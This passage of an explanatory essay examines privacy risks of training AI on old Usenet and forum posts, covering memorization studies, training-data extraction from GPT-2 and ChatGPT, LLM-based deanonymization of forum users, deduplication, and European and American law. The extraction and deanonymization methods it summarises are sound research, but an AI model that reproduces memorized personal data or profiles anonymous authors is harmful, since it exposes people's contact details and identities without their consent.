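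GPT-2 also combined unrelated memorized fragments. In one sample, it described a real murder but named as the killer someone who had died in a different crime. A model could similarly harm an author by attributing a stranger's words to them.

GPT-2 was trained more than once even on text that appeared in a single document. Its training went through the data about twelve times, and many of the memorized strings were repeated within their document. Carlini and Tramèr's team studied a page that listed the same Reddit links over and over. The largest version of GPT-2 could produce every link that occurred at least 33 times on the page, or about 400 times over the twelve passes, but none of the links the team lists with 17 or fewer occurrences.

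The 2022 study measured these effects in models of different sizes trained on the Pile, the corpus that included the Ubuntu chat logs and Hacker News. The researchers deliberately chose many repeated passages, so the trends matter more than the percentages themselves. Each tenfold increase in model size raised the share of extractable passages by 19 percentage points. Longer prompts also raised it, from 33% with 50 tokens of context to 65% with 450 for the largest model. Passages that occurred more often in the corpus were more likely to be extractable. To check that the models weren't just guessing well, the researchers gave the same prompts to GPT-2, which was trained on different data. It completed about 6% of the passages, compared with 40% for a model of similar size trained on the Pile. From a random sample, the researchers estimated that the largest model could repeat at least 1% of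 the corpus.

*Shared Path* (2025) found that longer prompts also increased memorization in multilingual models. Larger models usually memorized more too, although the largest model in one family did not.

The Pile also contained the Enron emails. Huang, Shao and Chang (2022) used them in *Are Large Pre-Trained Language Models Leaking Your Personal Information?* to test whether models reveal real people's email addresses. They collected 3,238 names with email addresses, leaving out Enron's own addresses because anyone could guess them from the employee's name. When they gave a model the 200 tokens that came before an address in the training data, it completed up to 8.80% of the addresses correctly. When they instead asked for a named person's address, it got at most one of the 3,238 right.

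They concluded that the models memorized sequences of text but were poor at connecting a person with an address. This is fairly reassuring, because someone who already has the text before an address can usually read the address too. But one prompt that used only a name did better, recovering 1.24% of the addresses. It imitated the header that an email program puts above a quoted message, and mailing-list archives are full of such headers. Models can also produce addresses when nobody is trying to extract them. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025) gives examples in which GPT-2 produced memorized work addresses in unrelated text, once in what reads like a video game guide.

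All of these models continued whatever text they received. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) tested a publicly available version of ChatGPT. Their first attempts found almost nothing, but they then discovered a way to disrupt its usual chatbot behaviour and extracted more than 10,000 distinct passages of training data for $200. One was an email signature with somebody's contact details. Of the outputs they checked for personal information, 16.9% contained memorized personal information. They gave OpenAI 90 days to respond before publishing.

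That percentage comes from outputs the researchers had provoked, so it does not describe ordinary conversations. The training that turns a model into a chatbot can also hide memorized text without removing it. When Nasr and colleagues gave ChatGPT the beginnings of passages it had already produced, it completed only 3.5% of them, while a related model with less chatbot training completed 75%.

### Newer models

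Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, returned to the Enron emails with much larger models. They chose 200 employees whose addresses did not follow an obvious pattern and invented 100 more as a control. DeepSeek-V3.1, which has 671 billion parameters, produced the correct address for 15.5% of the real employees when allowed several attempts. They then trained it further on about a thousand trivia questions without personal information, rewarding correct answers, and its score rose to 37%. Two smaller models started lower and also improved. The score for the invented employees stayed at zero in the training run they plotted, so the extra correct answers were not lucky guesses.

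Practice at recalling obscure facts probably also made it easier for the model to recall obscure addresses. A developer who tests a model for leaks and then trains it further on harmless data therefore needs to test it again. The researchers' general checks of the model's knowledge and of how often it refused to answer would not have revealed the change.

Luo, Chen and colleagues are much more sceptical in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (2026). They collected names, email addresses and phone numbers from ordinary web pages in 32 languages and tested three multilingual models that had trained on those pages. Given the preceding text, the largest model correctly completed 1.08% of the email addresses and 0.23% of the phone numbers. Almost all of these successes came when the prompt already contained most of the answer, such as a fax number that differed from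 the phone number by a digit or two. Among prompts that had little overlap with the answer, the success rate was nearly zero.

These results conflict less than they seem to. Zhang and Mireshghallah had removed the easily guessed addresses, and their largest model also produced dozens of real ones when they gave it no names. But people have been copying the famous Enron emails for two decades. Luo and colleagues' web pages are more like the places where Ruth might have left her phone number, so their result is probably the better guide to her risk. It may still understate the risk from current models, because they tested older ones with at most 13 billion parameters.

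Current chatbots can store long texts. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports that all four commercial models it tested reproduced large portions of copyrighted books. One of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, produced 95.8% of one book nearly word for word. But popular books exist online in many copies, which is rarely true of a forum post.

Only some of the evidence comes from conversations. GPT-2 produced forum text and names from a chat log, and several models have produced addresses from old emails. The signature ChatGPT produced could have come from a mailing list, but Nasr and colleagues do not trace it to one. The 2026 experiments used Enron emails, contact details from web pages, Wikipedia and books, so they are only indirect evidence about Usenet and forum posts in current models.

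### How quoting multiplies a post

Repetition is especially relevant to old discussions because replies could copy earlier messages. In the GPT-2 study, Carlini and Tramèr's team got the model to output links from the emails of John Podesta, the chairman of Hillary Clinton's 2016 presidential campaign, which WikiLeaks had published. They explain that a link sent only once could appear tens of times in the training data because each reply included the earlier messages.

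The same thing would happen to Ruth's paragraph about the seatpost. Two people quoted it in their replies. Suppose a third person answered one of them and left all the earlier text in place, so that four messages contain the paragraph. Three websites archive the newsgroup, and each shows every message twice, on its own page and on a page with the whole thread. A crawler that saves everything collects

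4 messages × 3 archives × 2 pages = 24 copies.

If the developer trains on the data twice, the model meets the paragraph 48 times. Removing duplicates reduces the number of copies, but by how much depends on what the developer counts as a duplicate:

| What the developer keeps | Copies of Ruth's paragraph |
|---|---|
| Everything | 24 |
| One copy of each page | 8 |
| One copy of each message | 4 |
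| One copy of each message, without quotations | 1 |

The second row shows the case where the extractor removes each site's menus, so that pages from different archives match. That gives four message pages with one copy each and one thread page with four copies.

Some developers instead delete any run of fifty tokens that occurs more than once. This works well for many kinds of text, but Usenet programs put a ">" in front of every quoted line, and added another each time someone quoted the quotation. Fifty tokens usually cover more than one line, so the run in a reply would contain a ">" that is missing from Ruth's original, and an exact search would treat the two as different text.

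Her signature is at greater risk than her paragraph, because her remark about her brother occurs only in this thread. If she posted forty messages, keeping one copy of each still leaves forty copies of her phone number, even if nobody quoted her. A short signature may also be under fifty tokens.

### Most posts are never repeated

Defenders of training can reasonably reply that models will never repeat the great majority of posts. Carlini and Lee's team found that the fairly small models they tested rarely memorized text inserted only once into the training data. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites estimates that models memorize between 0.1% and 10% of the sequences in their training data, and cautions that these are averages for particular models and methods.

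Averages also hide large differences between texts. The 2026 study that compared old and new Wikipedia passages also tested Llama 3.1 70B on whole books. By its measure, the model had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* but practically nothing of *Killer Instinct*, a novel from the same collection of training data. An obscure post is presumably closer to *Killer Instinct* in how much of it a model memorizes.

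Memorized text can be practically impossible to extract. Cooper and colleagues count a passage as memorized if the model gives it a far higher probability than similar text it was not trained on, but that probability can still be tiny. If it is 10⁻²¹, a person sending a thousand queries a second would need nearly seven times the age of the universe to have a 95% chance of seeing the passage once. With a more realistic limit of 100,000 attempts, they could expect to extract only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* word for word.

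This is a good answer to the fear that a chatbot will repeat Denise's post about her illness to a stranger, but a weaker one for authors as a group. If a model had memorized only 0.1% of the 408 million posts in the Usenet collection for sale, that would still be about 400,000 posts. This is only a rough illustration, because the published rates are for short passages, but nobody can tell authors in advance whether their posts will be among those memorized. A failed attempt to extract a post doesn't prove that the model hasn't memorized it, as Nasr and colleagues' experience with ChatGPT shows.

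### What deduplication and differential privacy achieve

Deduplication, which removes repeated passages from training data, is the most practical protection against memorization. Carlini and Lee's team compared models trained on the same web text with and without deduplication. Of the passages that occurred fewer than 35 times before deduplication, the ordinary model had memorized 3.6% and the model trained on deduplicated text 1.2%. Deduplication did not help with passages that had occurred more than about a hundred times. The researchers suspect that any method fast enough to process hundreds of gigabytes misses some copies, and it is likely to miss several when a passage has hundreds of slightly different copies.

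Deduplication removes little of value from most web text, because the repeated parts are often menus and legal notices, but it does more harm to conversations. A reply such as "No, that will damage the frame" makes no sense without the quotation above it, which is why the seller of the Usenet collection kept quoted text. A developer could keep one full copy of each thread in order and remove the quotations. The earlier messages would then provide the context, if the archive has them all.

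Differential privacy offers a guarantee instead of an average improvement. During training, the software limits how far any one record can change the weights, then adds random noise. The drawbacks reported in the early studies are considerable. Training takes longer, and the resulting models are less accurate, particularly on rare facts, because the noise obscures information found in only a few records. Rare technical knowledge is one of the main reasons developers want old forums, so they would lose part of the data's value.

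The guarantee also weakens when several records contain the same information, as Brown and colleagues warned. If each web page is a record, the 24 copies of Ruth's paragraph could be on as many as 15 pages, 12 with a single message and three with a thread. With ε = 1 for one page, the bound for all 15 is *e*¹⁵, a factor of more than three million, which is too large to protect anyone. The guarantee would be more useful if it covered everything one person had written, but Carlini and colleagues point out in the GPT-2 study that text from the open web has no labels showing who wrote it.

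Some discussion archives do have such labels. A developer could use TestiMole's author numbers, for instance, to limit each person's total influence on the model, though the limit wouldn't cover that person's words when quoted in other people's posts.

### Working out who wrote a post

A model can also expose authors without repeating anything they wrote, such as when someone gives it a person's posts and asks where the writer lives or what they do for a living. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) reports that Robin Staab and colleagues found language models could infer traits such as location, occupation and income from online text with high accuracy. A later system, AutoProfiler, got between 85% and 92% of such traits right.

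A patient human reader could also find these clues. A woman might complain about a particular tram line, recall sitting an exam that schools have since abolished, and ask how to sleep after night shifts on a ward, all in three threads over five years. Together, those posts reveal her city, her approximate age and probably her job. Few people would bother to read all three threads, but a model can do it in seconds.

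Lermen and colleagues tested whether models could identify people from such clues. They took 338 Hacker News users who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles and removed the links, names and other direct identifiers. A model that could search the web correctly identified 67% of them, and 90% of the names it gave were right. This cost between one and four dollars per person.

For larger tests, they had models summarise each account's posts, search for similar profiles and compare the best candidates. They reported how many people the method could match while getting 99% of its answers right, and compared this with an older statistical technique:

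| Task | With language models | Older technique |
|---|---|---|
| Match a LinkedIn profile to one of about 89,000 Hacker News accounts | 45.1% | 0.1% |
| Match a Reddit user's posts in a general film forum to their posts in smaller ones | 2.8% | 0% |
| Match a Reddit user's older comments to their comments at least a year later | about 33% | almost none |

The low figure for film forums comes from a test in which the researchers used only people's opinions about films. The more films a person had discussed in both places, the easier they were to match. If the researchers accepted one wrong answer in ten, they could match 3.1% of people who had discussed one film in both places and 48.1% of those who had discussed ten or more.

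The highest figures probably overstate how easily someone who is trying to stay anonymous can be identified. People who link their account to their employment history have little reason to be careful in their posts. The Reddit tests split one account in two, but a person may write quite differently from a second account they want to keep separate. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge these problems, and for ethical reasons they did not try to unmask truly anonymous accounts on either site. They did try to identify scientists in published interviews from which the publisher had removed identifying details. Of 33 scientists who had talked about their past research, they believe they identified nine, though they could not confirm every match.

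Before language models, unmasking forum users required hours of skilled detective work, neatly structured data, or a technical weakness in the site. Lermen and colleagues mention a study of an anonymous job-market forum for economists, in which researchers exploited a flaw in how the site generated usernames and recovered the internet addresses behind 66% of posts. The newer methods need neither a software flaw nor a skilled investigator. They use what people wrote, so a forum's owner cannot fix the problem by updating the software.

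### Corpora that only replace names

Pseudonymization protects people against a casual reader. But when each author gets a number, as in TestiMole, their posts stay linked and form the kind of profile a model needs to identify them. If author 48213 wrote 300 messages about a rare illness, a small town and a job at the local school, someone could identify them without learning their username.

A compiler could make profiling authors harder by giving people a new number in each thread, since a reader would first have to work out which posts came from the same person. But researchers could then no longer follow one person over time, and a developer could no longer protect authors by limiting each one's influence on a model.

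Removing more from the text helps only up to a point. Lermen and colleagues cite research on medical records and chatbot conversations in which commercial tools deleted the obvious identifiers but left enough context to infer sensitive facts. They also cite work showing that a language model can rewrite text to hide personal traits while keeping it useful, and a study in which even the best models struggled to identify people in anonymized court decisions. Careful editing can evidently work, but it is much easier for a court editing one judgment at a time than for someone compiling hundreds of millions of posts.

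Lermen and colleagues suggest that websites restrict bulk exports of their users' posts, but a public corpus is a bulk export that anyone can keep. Compilers who want to protect authors therefore have to consider who may download the text as well as what to remove from it. These methods work on text given to the model after training, so leaving posts out of training is not enough. Even if every AI company excluded Denise's posts, a former colleague could copy them from the archive into a chatbot and ask whether she wrote them.

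## What platforms, courts and regulators have decided

Authors can rarely stop anyone from copying a public archive, so control depends largely on who has the legal right to allow or forbid copying. Large platforms claim that right through their terms of service, and American courts are now considering its limits. In Europe, the dispute falls mainly under data protection law, which gives rights to the people a post is about, whoever owns the website.

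### Consent through terms of service

Reddit's users keep the copyright in what they write, but anyone who opens an account gives the company a licence to use it. The licence is free, worldwide, perpetual and irrevocable, and Reddit can pass it on to other companies. The current user agreement gives training AI models as an example of a use the licence covers.

Reddit began selling access on this basis in 2024 and gave no share of the money to the people who wrote the posts and comments. It made a deal with Google in February, worth about $60 million a year according to Reuters, and one with OpenAI in May. Reddit then had roughly 17 billion posts and comments, so Google's payment comes to about a third of a cent each per year.

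The licence is probably sufficient for copyright, but it is poor evidence that users agreed to AI training, because it covers every use, including ones nobody had thought of when they signed up. A version from 2014 already let Reddit use posts for any purpose, including commercial ones, and authorise others to do the same. Someone who asked an advice forum about a divorce that year therefore licensed their words for a kind of product that did not yet exist. Such a licence also binds only the person who accepts it, so Ruth could not have given up her brother's privacy by accepting one.

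Stack Overflow, the programming site in the Stack Exchange network, announced its own deal with OpenAI in May 2024. Its users publish their answers under a Creative Commons licence, which lets anyone reuse them if they credit the author and share adaptations on the same terms. OpenAI promised to credit the Stack Overflow community in ChatGPT, which is not the same as crediting the person who wrote an answer. Some users deleted their best answers or replaced them with protest messages. Moderators restored the answers and suspended some of these users, one for seven days.

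The moderators' argument was reasonable, because deleting a good answer hurts everyone who later has the same problem. Deletion would not have kept the answer from AI companies either, since Stack Overflow had published copies of its whole archive for years. But the rule against deletion also protected the company's new source of income by preventing users from taking back what they had already contributed.

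Terms are harder to defend when a company changes them after someone has posted. A person normally has to learn of new terms and accept them for them to apply. Websites usually treat continued use as acceptance, which might work for someone who still logs in but not for someone who left in 2009. In February 2024 the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, warned that quietly rewriting terms to allow AI training could be unfair or deceptive, particularly if a company applied the new terms to data it already held.

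Stack Exchange had a similar dispute in 2019, when it announced that all its content, including old answers, was now under a newer Creative Commons licence. Users objected that it could not relicense text it did not own, and the company later labelled each post with the licence version that applied when the author wrote it. Applying the terms in force when a post was written would also make sense for AI training, although it would help Reddit's users very little because their old terms were so broad.

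No company could set terms for all of Usenet. Ruth presumably accepted her university's rules for using its computers, but she made no agreement with DejaNews or with anyone who later compiled a corpus. Many mailing lists had no written terms, or only an owner's announcement that there would be an archive. Independent web forums often did have terms, and a company that buys a forum may also acquire the licence its users granted. If the owner stops paying for the server, no operator is left to license the posts or complain about copying. The authors or their heirs still hold the copyright, but they are still hard to find. An AI company may therefore have to negotiate with Reddit, while it can take posts from a dead forum for free.

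### Reddit's lawsuits

Reddit sued Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, in a California state court in June 2025. It alleges that Anthropic's bots copied posts for training in breach of the user agreement, and kept visiting the site after Anthropic said they had stopped. Reddit did not sue for copyright infringement. It does not own most of the posts, and an AI company accused of infringement can argue fair use, which permits some unlicensed copying but is no defence to breach of contract. Vivek Jayaram, an intellectual property lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Tries to Keep Reddit Scraping Row in Federal Court*, said Reddit was avoiding copyright claims because they are "harder to prove".

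Anthropic had the case moved to a federal court, arguing that it was really a copyright dispute. The federal Copyright Act overrides, or preempts, a state-law claim that concerns the kind of work copyright covers and asserts a right equivalent to one copyright grants. Preemption helped the scraping company Bright Data defeat a suit by X, formerly Twitter, in 2024. The judge objected that X was trying to control the copying of posts that belonged to its users.

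Judge Trina Thompson rejected Anthropic's argument in March 2026 and sent the case back to the state court. She agreed that Reddit's content is the kind of work copyright covers, but found that each claim involved something more than copying. In one claim, the additional element was the privacy of Reddit's users, according to Crowell & Moring's *Northern District of California Court Holds State Tort and Contract Claims* (2026). Reddit accuses Anthropic of interfering with promises Reddit had made to its users about their posts.

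The ruling decides only which court will hear the case. Rijo (2026) explains in *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court* that federal judges must send a case back if there is any doubt about whether it belongs with them. Thompson wrote that the user agreement bound Anthropic, but she was relying on allegations that Anthropic had not yet had to answer. Anthropic's lawyer called the contract "an allegation of a bargain".

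Reddit brought a second suit in New York in October 2025, against SerpApi, Perplexity and two other companies. SerpApi sells a tool that copies Google's search results, which include extracts from Reddit posts. Reddit alleges that Perplexity used the tool to supply its AI search engine. The dispute concerns looking up posts to answer people's questions rather than training, but developers who collect training data face many of the same technical barriers.

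Reddit is suing under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a 1998 law that forbids bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. The measure in this case is Google's SearchGuard, which tests whether a visitor is a person or a program. Reddit's *Complaint* (2025) states that Perplexity's citations of Reddit increased forty-fold after Reddit told it to stop.

Perplexity replied that this law does not prohibit buying scraped data, and complained of a "daisy chain" of steps between itself and the alleged wrongdoing, as Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity Blasts Reddit’s ‘Daisy Chain’ Site-Scraping Claims* (2026) reports. SerpApi argued that Reddit could not claim an injury over posts its users had written. It also pointed out that Reddit's privacy policy tells users their posts may appear in a chatbot's responses, according to PPC Land's *SerpApi pushes to kill Reddit's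 DMCA suit over Google scraping*. In a SerpApi press release (2026), the company's chief executive said that millions of people had posted on Reddit "publicly, freely, and in good faith" and that Reddit now wanted to make money from their contributions.

At the end of July 2026 the judge let most of the DMCA claims go ahead. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026), he compared SearchGuard to a door with facial recognition that opens for residents but not for other visitors, so it could count as controlling access even though anyone can read the search results. He also found that Reddit had plausibly described its own injuries, including lost licensing income and harm to the copyright in posts the company itself had written.

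Reddit's *Plaintiff's Consolidated Response in Opposition* (2026) puts the number of these posts, comments and other works in the tens of thousands, on a site with billions. So at most about one in ten thousand works on Reddit helped to establish this injury. The judge also accepted that scraping could damage Reddit's reputation by undermining its delete button, which helps people speak candidly about subjects such as addiction and fertility. This argument is closer to what users care about, because deleting a post for fear of exposure doesn't work if a scraper has kept a copy.

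The judge dismissed Reddit's claims of unjust enrichment and unfair competition because copyright law preempted them. Four months earlier, Thompson had found that the same two kinds of claim were not preempted in the Anthropic case. The facts differ, but courts have not settled how far platforms can use state law to control the copying of their users' posts. The same summer, another federal judge dismissed Google's DMCA suit against SerpApi over SearchGuard, partly because Google had not shown that copyright owners authorised the system. Google may file again.

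Old archives are unlikely to benefit even if Reddit wins. *Ziff Davis v OpenAI* (Sookman, 2025) describes a New York ruling that ignoring a site's robots.txt file does not break the DMCA's rule against bypassing access controls. A volunteer who keeps a mailing-list archive online may have no stronger protection than that file, and probably cannot afford lawyers.

Masnick and Cushing, of the technology site Techdirt, object that Reddit has no copyright interest in its users' posts and that suits like this one close off the open web to everyone. They are right that Reddit's interests differ from those of its users. Reddit objects to companies taking posts without paying, but it licenses the same posts for training, and users cannot exclude theirs from those deals. Any damages it wins will go to Reddit. However, no single user could afford this lawsuit, and a platform that makes companies respect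 deletions gives its users some protection they would not otherwise have. Neither case has produced a final decision. Law360's *Proskauer Won't Rep Perplexity In Reddit Data-Scraping Suit* reports that in November 2026 Perplexity gave up trying to use a law firm that had once represented Reddit.

### Legitimate interest in Europe

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company needs a legal basis for using personal data, even if the data are public. Consent is one possible basis, but AI companies that scrape the web usually rely on another, legitimate interest. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, set out how this basis applies to AI models in its Opinion 28/2024. In July 2026 it published a more detailed draft, *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI*. It took comments on the draft until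 30 October, so the final version may differ.

The EDPB thinks that scrapers will rarely be able to rely on consent, because they have no relationship with the people whose data they collect. It also says that neither posting in public nor the absence of a robots.txt file counts as consent. A company that relies on legitimate interest instead has to meet three conditions.

It must have an interest that is lawful, clearly described and real. Developing a chatbot can qualify, so this is usually the easy part.

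The data must also be necessary for that interest, meaning that using them would serve it and that no less intrusive method would work equally well. A developer would struggle to explain why it needed the telephone number in Ruth's signature, since Soldaini and colleagues' models did just as well without such details. It could more easily justify using her advice about ammonia, but it may have to explain why it needs all of Usenet and not just the newsgroups where people exchanged that kind of advice.

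Finally, the interests and rights of the people concerned must not outweigh the company's interest. The balance depends on how sensitive the data are, how much the company collects, what could happen to the people concerned and what they could reasonably expect. The EDPB warns that people may censor themselves if they fear that a model could identify them. A company can strengthen its case with safeguards, such as leaving out especially sensitive sites, removing duplicates so that the model memorizes less, or letting people object before collection starts.

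In one of the EDPB's examples, a developer uses only freely accessible text that people clearly made public themselves, limits memorization, respects copyright objections, lists its sources and makes it easy for people to exercise their rights. The EDPB considers such a developer would generally pass. Tomasz's answer about Perl fits this example well. A Usenet collection could fit it too, only if the developer had taken those precautions.

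France's regulator, the CNIL, had taken a similar position in guidance from June 2025. It does not consider scraping illegal in itself, but expects developers to decide precisely what data they need, delete irrelevant personal data and avoid sites that clearly refuse scraping. Developers therefore have fairly consistent instructions in Europe, though the outcome still depends on the case.

### When an author had to expect it

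For a post from 1998, reasonable expectations are probably the most important part of the balancing test, but the law is unclear about which date to judge them by. The GDPR's introductory text refers to what a person could expect "at the time and in the context of the collection" of the data. A developer can argue that it collected Ruth's post in 2026, when everybody knew about chatbots. Ruth can answer that she decided what to write in 1998, and that nothing she learned later could change that decision. Her argument seems fairer, but the wording gives the developer a reasonable case.

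In two examples in the EDPB's draft, people can expect AI training if they upload to an open platform that warns them about scraping, but not if the platform blocks scrapers and promises not to allow AI training. Old newsgroups did neither, so the draft does not settle whether their users could expect it. Old forum posts come up directly only where the draft covers whether a developer must notify people individually. Under the draft, a developer with a very large collection going back twenty years, and no direct identifiers in it, may publish a notice on its website instead. The age of a post therefore counts in the developer's favour on notification, although it also makes it less likely that the author expected training.

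In July 2024, Brazil's data protection authority ordered Meta to stop training AI on Brazilian users' posts or face a daily fine. It did so partly because people had shared the posts with friends and communities, in some cases many years earlier, and would not necessarily have expected a company to use them to train AI systems that did not yet exist. The order was provisional, and the authority lifted it at the end of August after Meta agreed to notify users, make it easier to opt out and exclude minors' accounts. This allowed training to resume, although the objection about old posts remained.

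A German court reached much the same practical result in May 2025. After the kind of quick assessment used in urgent cases, the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused a consumer organisation's request to stop Meta's plan to train on adult users' public posts. It found that Meta had a legitimate interest and no equally effective alternative, and it gave weight to users' ability to object or make their posts private before training began. noyb's later poll suggests that the court overestimated this protection, because most users did not remember Meta's notices.

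Neither decision helps a company that scrapes Usenet. Ruth has no account with the developer and no reason to visit its website, so the safeguard that persuaded both authorities is almost useless to her.

### Health and other sensitive information

The GDPR gives extra protection to information about health, sexual orientation, political opinions and a few other subjects. Even a company with a legitimate interest may not use this information without a specific exception. One exception covers information that people have clearly made public about themselves. It might apply to Denise's post about her own illness, but not to her remark about her sister's symptoms or to what Ruth wrote about her brother.

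Taken literally, this would make almost any large crawl illegal, because no filter can find every remark of this kind. But in 2019 the EU's Court of Justice held that a search engine has to obey the prohibition within the limits of what it can do, which in practice mainly means when someone asks it to remove a result. The EDPB thinks similar reasoning could cover a developer that collects sensitive information only incidentally, provided it filters its sources, deletes what it finds and works to stop the model from repeating the rest.

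Under this approach, the comment about Ruth's brother in a bicycle newsgroup looks incidental. But nearly every thread on a forum for people with multiple sclerosis concerns somebody's health, so a developer that copies the whole forum can hardly call the health information it collects incidental. The approach's weakness is that the brother's protection may depend on his complaining, and he probably does not know the post exists.

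### Erasure and the contents of a model

People can demand that a company erase their data if it used them unlawfully or no longer needs them. They can also object to a use based on legitimate interest, for reasons to do with their own situation, and the company must then stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue. Ruth's brother can make such a request himself, because the information is about him. The obstacles grow with each step away from the original post:

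| Who receives the request | What they can do | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| The archive | Delete the post and edit replies that quote it | Other archives have copies |
| The compiler of a corpus | Leave the text out of later versions | Customers already have the earlier ones |
| The developer, about its training data | Exclude the text from the next model | It may not be able to tell whose text it is |
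| The developer, about a finished model | Block certain outputs or train again | Blocking leaves the weights unchanged, and training again is expensive |

The third obstacle results partly from privacy protection. A company that does not need to identify people has no duty to keep information just to answer their requests. Someone who wants to use their rights must supply the missing details, so Ruth would have to show that she was the student behind a university address that stopped working decades ago.

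Regulators disagree about whether a trained model contains any personal data to erase. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in July 2024 that a language model contains none, because training breaks text into tokens and stores only mathematical relationships between them. On this view, people have rights over the training data and over a chatbot's output about them, but not over the model itself. The EDPB's Opinion 28/2024 rejects this as a general rule and treats a model as anonymous only if the likelihood of obtaining personal data from it, whether deliberately or by accident, is insignificant.

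The extraction experiments support the EDPB's approach, because models that store text only as weights still produced real email addresses. But most people's posts probably cannot be extracted, and a model could contain personal data about a few thousand people without containing anything about Ruth. The EDPB's test applies to a whole model, so it is poorly suited to deciding an individual request.

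If a company trained a model unlawfully, the EDPB's 2024 opinion allows regulators to order it to erase the data or, in an extreme case, the model. Regulators must consider whether such an order would be proportionate, and for one old post it almost certainly would not be. Under CNIL guidance from 2025, cost and technical difficulty can sometimes justify refusing a request about a model. In its 2026 draft, the EDPB acknowledges that developers cannot easily delete personal data from a trained model, and recommends output filters for now. Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026) welcomes this admission but criticises the EDPB for not always adjusting its requirements to reflect it.

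Similar doubts apply to corpora that replace names with codes. In September 2025 the Court of Justice ruled in *EDPS v SRB* that such data may be personal for an organisation that can match the codes to people but not for a recipient that realistically cannot. IDPC's *EDPB sheds light on anonymisation and web scraping for generative AI* (2026) reports that the EDPB has since adopted guidelines on anonymisation that take the ruling into account. Lermen and colleagues showed how cheaply a language model can identify people from their posts, which makes it harder for a developer that downloads TestiMole to argue that the corpus's numbered authors are anonymous.

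### A proposed change to European law

The EU may soon make it easier for developers to use personal data for AI. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed adding a clause to the GDPR that would recognise AI development as a legitimate interest. The member states' governments at first opposed the clause and left it out of their April 2026 draft (Agence Europe, *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*), but in October they approved a version called Article 88bis. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Daten-Omnibus* that it would let companies rely on legitimate interest, without consent, when they develop or operate AI. It is not yet law. The European Parliament expects to adopt its own position in February 2027 and must then negotiate with the governments.

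Cornelißen points out that companies already rely on legitimate interest, so the clause would partly confirm what they do now. The campaign group noyb reads it much more broadly in *AI* (2026), arguing that companies' interests would automatically prevail, even over those of people who were never their customers and even for chat messages written decades ago. noyb's founder, Max Schrems, called this "digital expropriation". The governments added references to the right to object and to companies' existing duties, but noyb says these would apply anyway.

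White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* gives a more neutral account, in which the governments describe the change as a clarification and stress the need for safeguards. If courts also saw it as a clarification, the clause might settle only that AI development is a legitimate purpose, and companies would still have to weigh that purpose against people's rights. If courts read it as noyb does, people who wrote old posts would lose their best argument, because what they could have expected in 1998 would no longer matter much.

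### The United States

American authors have far fewer rights of this kind. The United States has no general federal privacy law, and state laws tend to exempt public information. California's law is among the strictest, but it excludes information that people made public themselves. Its right to deletion applies to data a business collected from the person, so it may not cover a post that a developer scraped from an archive.

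In theory, authors have a copyright claim because they own what they wrote. But an American author generally has to register a work before suing over it, and can get the fixed sums known as statutory damages only if they registered early enough. Hardly anyone registers a newsgroup post. Without those damages, an author would have to prove an actual loss, and it is difficult to see what Ruth lost financially when a model was trained on her advice about a seatpost. The developer would also argue fair use. In June 2025, two federal judges in California accepted that defence for training on books. One of them stressed that other authors might win with better evidence of harm to their sales, but Ruth did not sell her posts.

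Her brother has no copyright claim, because she wrote the sentence about him. In Europe he could ask a developer to remove it and complain to a regulator if the developer refused. In the United States he would mostly rely on the goodwill of whoever holds a copy.

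## How well opt-outs work

Few authors can forbid training outright, so most available controls are opt-outs, which are signals or requests to leave text out of an archive, crawl or training run that would otherwise include it. An early example was Usenet's X-No-Archive header, which authors could set themselves. Today it is mostly website owners who can opt out.

### Blocking crawlers with robots.txt

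A website's owner can put a file called robots.txt at a fixed address on the site, listing crawlers by name and the pages each should not fetch. For example, the lines "User-agent: GPTBot" and "Disallow: /" mean that OpenAI's training crawler should stay off the whole site. Compliant crawlers read the file about once a day and apply any new rules then. The server does not enforce the rules, so a crawler that ignores the file still gets the pages.

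European copyright law gives robots.txt some legal force. As Lawenda explains in *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026), companies may copy lawfully accessible text for data mining unless the copyright owner has reserved this use "by machine-readable means". The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to respect such reservations. But the copyright in a forum post usually belongs to the member who wrote it, and only the site's owner can edit robots.txt.

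Owners also have to know which crawlers to name. *Putting GenAI on Notice* (2025), a law article, notes that an owner who has never heard of a crawler can keep it out only by banning all crawlers, including those of search engines. Some owners get the names wrong. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024), an audit of training data sources, found that 4.5% of websites blocked names that Anthropic says it does not use, but not ClaudeBot, the name it does use.

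### How many sites refuse

The audit covered 14,000 web domains behind three public training corpora, C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. About 4,000 of the domains were the largest sources of text, and the other 10,000 were a random sample. For each one, Longpre and colleagues collected monthly copies of robots.txt and the terms of service going back to 2016. They counted a token as restricted if its domain completely blocked the crawler of at least one AI developer or web archive. Between mid-2023 and April 2024, the restricted share of each whole corpus rose from about 1% to between 5% and 7%. Among the largest domains, it rose from under 3% to between 20% and 33% in a year. News sites, forums and social media drove most of the increase.

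Terms of service were much stricter, restricting roughly half of the tokens, but they often contradicted robots.txt. Among C4's largest domains, 35.1% of the tokens came from sites whose terms forbade crawling but whose robots.txt did not. Another 20.3% came from sites with some restrictions in robots.txt but no terms of service. A crawler normally reads only robots.txt, whereas a court would probably give more weight to the terms, so a site with only one of them is poorly protected.

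These percentages describe text that was already in the corpora, and anyone who has a copy can still train on it. A restriction affects only what crawlers collect afterwards.

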